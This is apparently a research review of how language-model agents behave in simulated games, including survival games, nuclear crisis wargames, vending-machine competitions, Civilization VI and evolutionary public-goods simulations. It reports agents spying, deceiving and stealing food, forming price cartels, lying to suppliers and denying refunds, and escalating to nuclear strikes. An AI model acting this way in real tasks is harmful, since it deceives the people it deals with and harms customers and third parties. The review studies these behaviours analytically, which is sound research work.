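DeepSeek-R1 committed 4.3 violations per game, of which 3.7 were spying and the rest deception. None were theft, so the violations don't show that it took anything. The prompt also described food as a "zero-sum game", mentioned that robbing others was possible and made avoiding death the top priority. Looking for extra food under those instructions is little evidence of a general tendency towards rivalry.

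In a separate test, the robot started with no food, its owner with 10 units and the other human with 100. The labelling system checked only the robot's first plan for the day. Across ten plans, DeepSeek-R1 had 36 violations, 17 of them thefts, while o4-mini had 2 and DeepSeek-V3 none. Stealing from someone with 100 units to avoid starvation is selfish, but it doesn't require wanting to have more than the other person. Adding an ethical instruction removed all the violations, while adversarial prompts in another test raised them sharply in every model.

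Food is zero-sum in that one agent can gain a unit only if another loses it, but survival isn't zero-sum when everyone begins with enough for several days. A human with 100 units could keep the robot alive for a week and still have 79 left. Such outcomes are easy to miss if the prompt presents every transfer as somebody's loss.

*ALYMPICS* (2023), an earlier survival game, had agents bid money for a limited resource. When the resource was scarce, fewer agents survived and the lowest winning bids were higher. Selfish bidders would behave the same way, since a dead agent has no use for money.

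### Deadlines and objectives in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each action had a score, such as 175 for nuclear posturing, 450 or more for using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war.

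Twelve of the 21 games had an explicit deadline. GPT-5.2 lost every game it played without one, and the median score of its highest action in those games was 175. With a deadline, it won 75 per cent of its games and the median rose to 900. Claude Sonnet 4 reached about 850 in both kinds of game, but its share of wins fell from 100 per cent without a deadline to 33 per cent with one.

GPT-5.2 might become far more aggressive when time is short. But each deadline came with its own scenario, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the study can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the stakes. The simulation replaced a few choices with more extreme ones to represent accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, although it had already chosen very severe actions. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

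None of the models made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. Payne suggests that training may have made surrender difficult for them, or that they saw any concession as fatal to their reputation. The rules may also explain this, because every game ended with a winner and a loser. A player about to lose at the deadline has little reason to accept a smaller defeat if all defeats count the same.

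*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a crisis game between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, and again when Red received additional tactical nuclear weapons. But they used nuclear weapons when Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

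That result suggests that the objective explains the behaviour more than any general aggressiveness in the models, which other writers attribute to the amount of deterrence theory in the training text. League and Dawson claim no more than this because they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in a second way, since players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

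A larger experiment could test this by giving the same models the same crisis in four versions, with and without an assigned objective and with and without a menu. If every model escalated mainly when it had an assigned objective, the objective would be the main cause. If some models escalated in all four versions, their training would be a better explanation. Adding a deadline to half of the games, without changing the story, would also answer Payne's open question.

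### Competing vending machines

The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location.

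The public accounts of the Arena describe striking moments from a few runs, with little information about how often similar things happened. They do show agents using options that a simple resource game doesn't offer.

In July 2026, the competitors were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they could email one another under pseudonyms. In TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

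Selfishness is enough to explain the betrayal. If every customer went to the cheapest machine, Sol would earn 64 cents on every sale instead of 65 cents on a third of them. A rivalrous agent would have made the same move, because it would also put Sol ahead of the other sellers. The sellers had cooperated at their customers' expense, as with the low bids for network capacity, and breaking the agreement made drinks slightly cheaper.

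Claude models have repeatedly formed price cartels in these tests, though the extent varies by version. Futurism reported a cartel formed by Claude Opus 4.6. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier versions, and also earned less. The behaviour returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to initiate price collusion against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

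Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. In the printed excerpt, the agent expected to profit from this arrangement, so the plan need not reflect a wish for dominance for its own sake. Andon Labs describes the aim of the single-player test as maximising the money balance, and an agent with the same aim in the Arena would want to control a supply chain because it earns money.

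Dishonest tactics aren't always the most profitable, either. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena using clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was praising his own company's model, and one comparison can't show which approach earns more.

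The Arena would be a much better test of rivalry if an agent could, for example, spend $50 to destroy $200 of a competitor's savings without affecting that competitor's stock, prices or customers. An agent told only to maximise its own balance should never pay for that.

### Contests with one winner

Some simulations make rivalry part of the task. *Agent Island* has models cooperate, argue and persuade one another in a winner-take-all game, a format that suits its purpose of ranking them. Helping another agent is useful only as a way to win, and a model that gives up some of its own position to weaken a rival may be playing correctly.

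The AI Village, run by AI Digest, began with more cooperative tasks. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes 19 models that received 16 goals between April and December 2025, including raising money for charity. Each agent had its own computer and internet access, and the agents could coordinate in a shared chat.

In a later AI Digest goal, *Compete to be the best AI Assistant!*, agents spent five days competing in a role-play that included a grant for marine biology and a festival for a letterpress. A unanimous vote named Claude Opus 4.8 the best assistant, largely because it was reliable while Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly made up facts. If the contestants were the voters, the losers must have voted for a competitor, which an agent determined to win wouldn't do. This account comes from AI Digest's summary, which is weak evidence because AI Digest warns elsewhere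 on its timeline that a model writes such summaries and that they may contain mistakes.

In one game of Civilization VI, an agent's inattention led to a nuclear attack. Players of this strategy game develop rival civilisations and can win in six ways, including diplomacy, culture and conquest. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes connecting agents to the game through 76 text-based tools. The agent was doing well and had a diplomatic victory within reach, but it failed to notice that French culture had been spreading across the map for about a hundred turns. After its other countermeasures failed, it used two nuclear devices on the French city of Toulouse in turn 305, but France still won.

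According to the paper, an agent playing through text sees only the information it requests, whereas a person would notice warnings and movements on the map. In another game, the agent let France spread its religion for 76 turns, although it had a tool for tracking religion and standing instructions to use it.

Only one civilisation can win the game, so the agent had a reason to stop the leader by almost any means, even though its attack on Toulouse may look like an extreme case of zero-sum behaviour. One run isn't enough to tell how often it would have done the same. To test its motives more fairly, researchers could score each civilisation on its own prosperity, regardless of who finishes first, and see whether the agent still bombs a neighbour that poses no military threat.

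## Simulated populations in which successful strategies spread

If users keep the agents that earn most and drop the rest, the mix of agents in use changes even if no individual agent changes. Researchers simulate this by having a population of agents play, totalling each agent's earnings, and giving the better earners more copies in the next generation. The result shows which strategies would spread if users chose agents only by their earnings. It is poor evidence of the agents' motives, because a strategy can spread without any agent trying to beat another.

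### One round of copying

In a hypothetical public goods game, four players each have one point to keep or contribute. The pot doubles and all four share it equally, so a player who contributes a point gets half a point back from it. The simulated population has 300 agents that always contribute and 100 that never do, and the simulation sorts them into groups of four at random.

On average, 2.25 of an agent's three partners then contribute, which earns the agent 1.125 points. A free-rider also keeps its own point and ends with 2.125, while a contributor gets back only half of its point and ends with 1.625. The 400 agents earn 700 points in total, and the free-riders earn 212.5 of these, or 30 per cent. If agents leave copies in proportion to their earnings, free-riders make up 30 per cent of the next generation, up from 25 per cent.

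| Copying steps | Free-riders | A contributor earns | A free-rider earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1.63 | 2.13 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.54 | 2.04 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 60% | 1.10 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.59 | 1.09 | 1.06 |

At every step, a free-rider earns half a point more than a contributor, so switching to free-riding always looks sensible to the individual user. But after ten steps, a free-rider earns less than a contributor did at the start.

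These imaginary agents never react to one another. A strategy that stops contributing when others free-ride could do better, and the language-model experiments test whether models produce such strategies.

### Strategies written as programs

Willis, Zhao and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, in the February 2026 version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had a model describe a strategy in words, which a model then turned into a program that chooses between cooperating and defecting without asking a model for each move. A program takes almost no compute to run, so hundreds can play at once, and a developer can read it before anyone uses it. The drawback is that the players can't talk.

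The prompt asked for either a "collective" or an "exploitative" strategy, without defining the words. Six models wrote about 500 programs of each kind for each game. They were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, all since surpassed. The programs played three games of 20 rounds:

- The public goods game is the one described above, with groups of up to 256.
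- In the threshold game, everyone gets 2 points if at least half of the group gives up a point. The group does best when exactly half contribute.
- In the stock game, a restrained player in a group of four takes an eighth of the stock and an unrestrained one takes a quarter. The stock recovers fully if all four hold back. If none does, it is gone after one round.

A later version of the paper shows typical programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for the public goods game. All three selfish programs keep their point in the first round and contribute later only if enough others have. Four copies of any one of them playing together would never contribute, so each would earn 20 points over 20 rounds instead of the possible 40.

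One copy of Claude's selfish program playing with three copies of its collective program would earn 45.75 points on average, while each of its partners would earn 34.25. The collective program contributes whenever at least half of the other players did so in the previous round, so the three copies keep contributing. The selfish program keeps its point in the first two rounds and the last, and contributes about half the time in between. A user comparing the two programs would switch to the selfish one, but a group of users who all did this would earn the minimum.

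### Instructions to exploit and to serve the group

Before simulating any copying, Willis and colleagues mixed each model's exploitative and collective programs in every proportion. They conclude that newer models tend to produce worse group outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. Groups of Claude's exploitative programs earned the minimum payoff in the public goods game. In the stock game, Claude, Gemini and GPT came close to the worst possible result unless most programs were collective, while the older Llama and Mistral did better.

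These models differ in more than age. Llama and Mistral are also the two that don't reason before answering. They often failed to turn their strategy descriptions into working programs, and excluding the failed programs probably left them with simpler strategies. DeepSeek-R1 is newer than both and does reason, but its groups did well in the public goods game even when every program was exploitative.

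Differences in how closely the models followed instructions may explain part of the pattern. Mistral's programs for the public goods game hardly changed with the instruction, with a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between the collective and exploitative versions, compared with 1.4 for Claude. A model that ignores a request to exploit others will look harmless in this test. The printed prompt also asks for a strategy of the chosen kind and then says to "align with the collective mindset". If the models received that line unchanged, the exploitative programs came from contradictory instructions. The later version names the requested attitude in both places.

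When every program was collective, the results depended on the game. DeepSeek's groups earned the maximum in the public goods game. In the stock game, only Claude's groups did so at every group size. In the threshold game, the collective programs of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek contributed more than necessary, much as Grok's players did in the collective-risk dilemma. GPT-5 Mini failed badly in the threshold game in groups of 16 or more, partly because some of its programs followed a rota unknown to the other players, then defected to punish them for missing their turn. The prompt had ruled out such schedules.

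### What spreads among 512 users

Willis and colleagues then gave each of 512 simulated users a model and an attitude, in equal shares. In each generation, every user's program played four games. The 64 top earners kept their programs. The other 448 each copied a user's model and attitude, with better earners more likely to be copied, and one in ten of these choices then changed at random. A user who copied "Claude, exploitative" received a fresh program from that set, not the copied user's own program.

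The table shows which combination was most common at the end of 100 simulations. In the last column, 0 is the lowest total payoff a group can get and 100 is the highest.

| Game | Group size | Most common at the end (number of simulations) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Claude, exploitative (100) | 20% |
| Threshold | 4 | Claude, exploitative (50); GPT, exploitative (50) | 52% |
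| Stock | 4 | Gemini, collective (91); GPT, collective (8); DeepSeek, collective (1) | 73% |
| Public goods | 64 | Claude, exploitative (100) | 12% |
| Threshold | 64 | Claude, exploitative (100) | 20% |
| Stock | 64 | Claude, exploitative (98); Gemini, exploitative (2) | 5% |

Exploitative programs won in every setting except the stock game with small groups. Groups of exploiters lose the most in that game, and with four players some groups consist entirely of collective programs. If half of the users are collective, one collective player in eight has three collective partners. With 64 players, practically no group is entirely collective, so the payoff from universal restraint never appears.

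Larger groups also change the incentives. The pot in the public goods game doubles regardless of group size, so a contributed point returns 0.5 points to the contributor in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. In the stock game, one unrestrained player lowers the next round's full stock by about 16 per cent in a group of four and by less than 1 per cent in a group of 64. The poor results in large groups therefore don't necessarily mean that the models reason worse about large groups.

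A combination could be the most common without taking over the population. With groups of four, no combination reached three quarters of the users in any simulation, even after 200 generations. Claude's exploitative programs reached that share in 14 generations on average in the public goods game with groups of 64.

Claude's success didn't carry over to the later version, which pitted Claude Haiku 4.5 against the two newer models from Google and OpenAI and asked for strategies using "selfish" and similar words. Players saw how many others had cooperated but not which ones. In large groups playing the public goods game, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini ended with 66 per cent of the users and selfish Claude with 6 per cent. The winning model depends on the other candidates and the prompt, while the success of selfish instructions in large groups is a more stable finding.

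### Tournaments with an uncertain end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) let models choose each move themselves in two-player games. They entered models from OpenAI and Google in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against ten simple programs, including tit-for-tat, with two copies of each entrant. The payoffs matched those in Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma. In the prompt, they told the models to maximise their total score and gave the probability that the match would end after each round.

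After every phase, the simulation multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of the ratio of its score to the average. A strategy that scored 10 per cent above average would grow by 21 per cent, before rounding to whole agents. The table covers the stronger pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperated | GPT cooperated | Gemini's copies, first → fifth phase | GPT's copies, first → fifth phase |
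|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 2 → 16 | 2 → 0 |

With these payoffs, the threat of lasting retaliation deters a selfish player only if the chance of another round is at least one half. Gemini's play fits that threshold, since it mostly cooperated when the chance was 90 or 75 per cent and almost never did when it was 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, the only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection, so by the end each side scored 1 point a round in nearly every match. Although selection favoured the highest scorers in each phase, the final population scored close to the minimum.

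Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini ruthless, but it had been told to maximise its score, and defecting was the way to do that in a match that would probably last one round. A rivalrous player would have defected too, so the choice doesn't distinguish rivalry from score-maximising. Payne and Alloui-Cros also stress that GPT-4o-mini cooperated more when matches were likely to end sooner, but its strategy may not have changed. Three quarters of those matches ended after the first move, so a model that opens by cooperating and retaliates later would have had fewer chances to retaliate, which would raise its cooperation rate.

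When the game had a 25 per cent chance of ending, no entrant gained or lost a copy in five phases, which the paper describes as a balance between strategies. Rounding could produce the same result. A strategy with two copies has to score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third and about 13 per cent below to lose one, so smaller differences in score don't change the number of copies.

The final tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and removed most of the simple programs. All three models cooperated in more than 92 per cent of their moves, and each kept at least three of its four copies. Every condition ran only once, and the models were small or already old in 2025. The weaker pair, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, is only of historical interest.

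### Separating selection from drift

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies agents playing a donor game, in which one agent gives up resources and another receives a larger amount. The top-earning half of each generation survived and passed on advice to new agents, which wrote their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents and did not reliably rise among Gemini 1.5 agents.

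The models' rewriting could have caused such changes without selection. If a model tends to make a strategy a little more cooperative each time it rewrites one, cooperation will rise no matter which agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that their design couldn't rule this out.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing control, though in a market for arithmetic answers rather than a resource game. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. New agents with rewritten versions of profitable agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. When longer answers cost more money instead, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, because the prompts that produced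 short answers also left less room for calculation.

In the control, where agents disappeared at random, accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance, but without the control a researcher might have credited all of the first market's improvement to selection.

The agents in this market had no information about how they earned money or that they could go bankrupt, and no memory of earlier rounds. None of them could have been cutting corners to save money, but the population came to behave as if its members were. A group of free-riders could arise in the same way from models that do not aim to free-ride.

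### Who is compared with whom

Copying spreads the strategy of whoever scores highest among the players compared, so the choice of which players to compare can turn selfish play into rivalrous play. For example, in the public goods game where each contributed token returns 1.2 tokens to every group member, a player who keeps its 20 tokens earns 4 fewer than if it had contributed them, but finishes 20 ahead of the contributors in its own group.

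If users compare agents only within one group of four, the keeper always earns more than the contributors and its strategy spreads. Its lead comes partly from lowering its partners' earnings, so the lead shrinks in a larger population with random groups, where those partners make up a smaller part of the comparison. In a population of N agents, a keeper's average lead over contributors is 72 ÷ (N − 1) − 4 tokens. The keeper is still 0.8 tokens ahead with 16 agents, but with 20 it is 0.2 behind and contributing spreads instead. Huynh and colleagues saw a similar shift in the collective-risk dilemma, where selection within a single group favoured the player who contributed least.

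### How strongly earnings affect copying

In the later version of their paper, Willis and colleagues varied how strongly a gap in earnings affects a user's decision to copy someone. Under weak selection, users often copy agents that earned less, while under strong selection they copy almost any agent that earned more and almost none that earned less.

| Game and group size | Users with collective instructions, weak → strong selection | Share of possible gain, weak → strong selection |
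|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 53% → 18% | 71% → 49% |
| Threshold, 4 | 26% → 24% | 67% → 56% |
| Stock, 4 | 61% → 12% | 83% → 94% |
| Public goods, 64 | 23% → 4% | 19% → 1% |
| Threshold, 64 | 24% → 3% | 26% → 24% |
| Stock, 64 | 36% → 6% | 24% → 8% |

Strong selection reduced the share of collective users in every row, but it didn't always lower groups' payoffs. In the small stock game, 87 per cent of users ended up with selfish programs written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the groups still captured 94 per cent of the possible gain. Gemini's selfish programs were more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round, and in this game a bad first round can ruin the stock. Selfish programs that show restraint when it is beneficial can evidently serve a small group well.

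Real users would also hesitate for reasons the simulations leave out, such as brand loyalty or the cost of switching. They may not even know what other people's agents earn.

### Whether groups compete

Selection between groups can favour strategies that selection between individuals disfavours. Suppose eight agents play the first public goods game in two groups, one with three contributors and a free-rider, the other with one contributor and three free-riders. The four contributors earn 5 of the 12 points, so copying individuals in proportion to their earnings reduces contributors from 50 to 42 per cent of the population. But the first group earns 7 points and the second 5, so copying whole groups in proportion to their earnings raises contributors to 54 per cent. A company would therefore select for contributing if it replaced entire teams of agents, but against it if it replaced the lowest-earning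 member of each team.

How agents are sorted into groups affects whether contributors spread, even when only individuals are copied. The four contributors earn 8 of the 12 points and spread if they share one group, but they earn 4 and decline if each group has two of them.

Mathematical biologists study the same conflict between competition within groups and competition between groups. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) describes equations with a term for each and examines which dominates in the long run. In the models of *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), stronger selection within groups lowers cooperation, and more variation between groups raises it. Neither paper involves language models, but the effect of variation between groups is consistent with the collapse of restraint in the larger stock game,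 since random groups of 64 differ from one another far less than random groups of four.

Fixed neighbours are another way to keep cooperators together. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* placed 50 GPT-4o agents in a network and let their prompts evolve for 100 generations in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation lasted in every network, though its stability depended heavily on who was connected to whom.

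Enforceable rules can change the direction of selection without any sorting, as contracts and mediators did in the simulation by Tewolde and colleagues.
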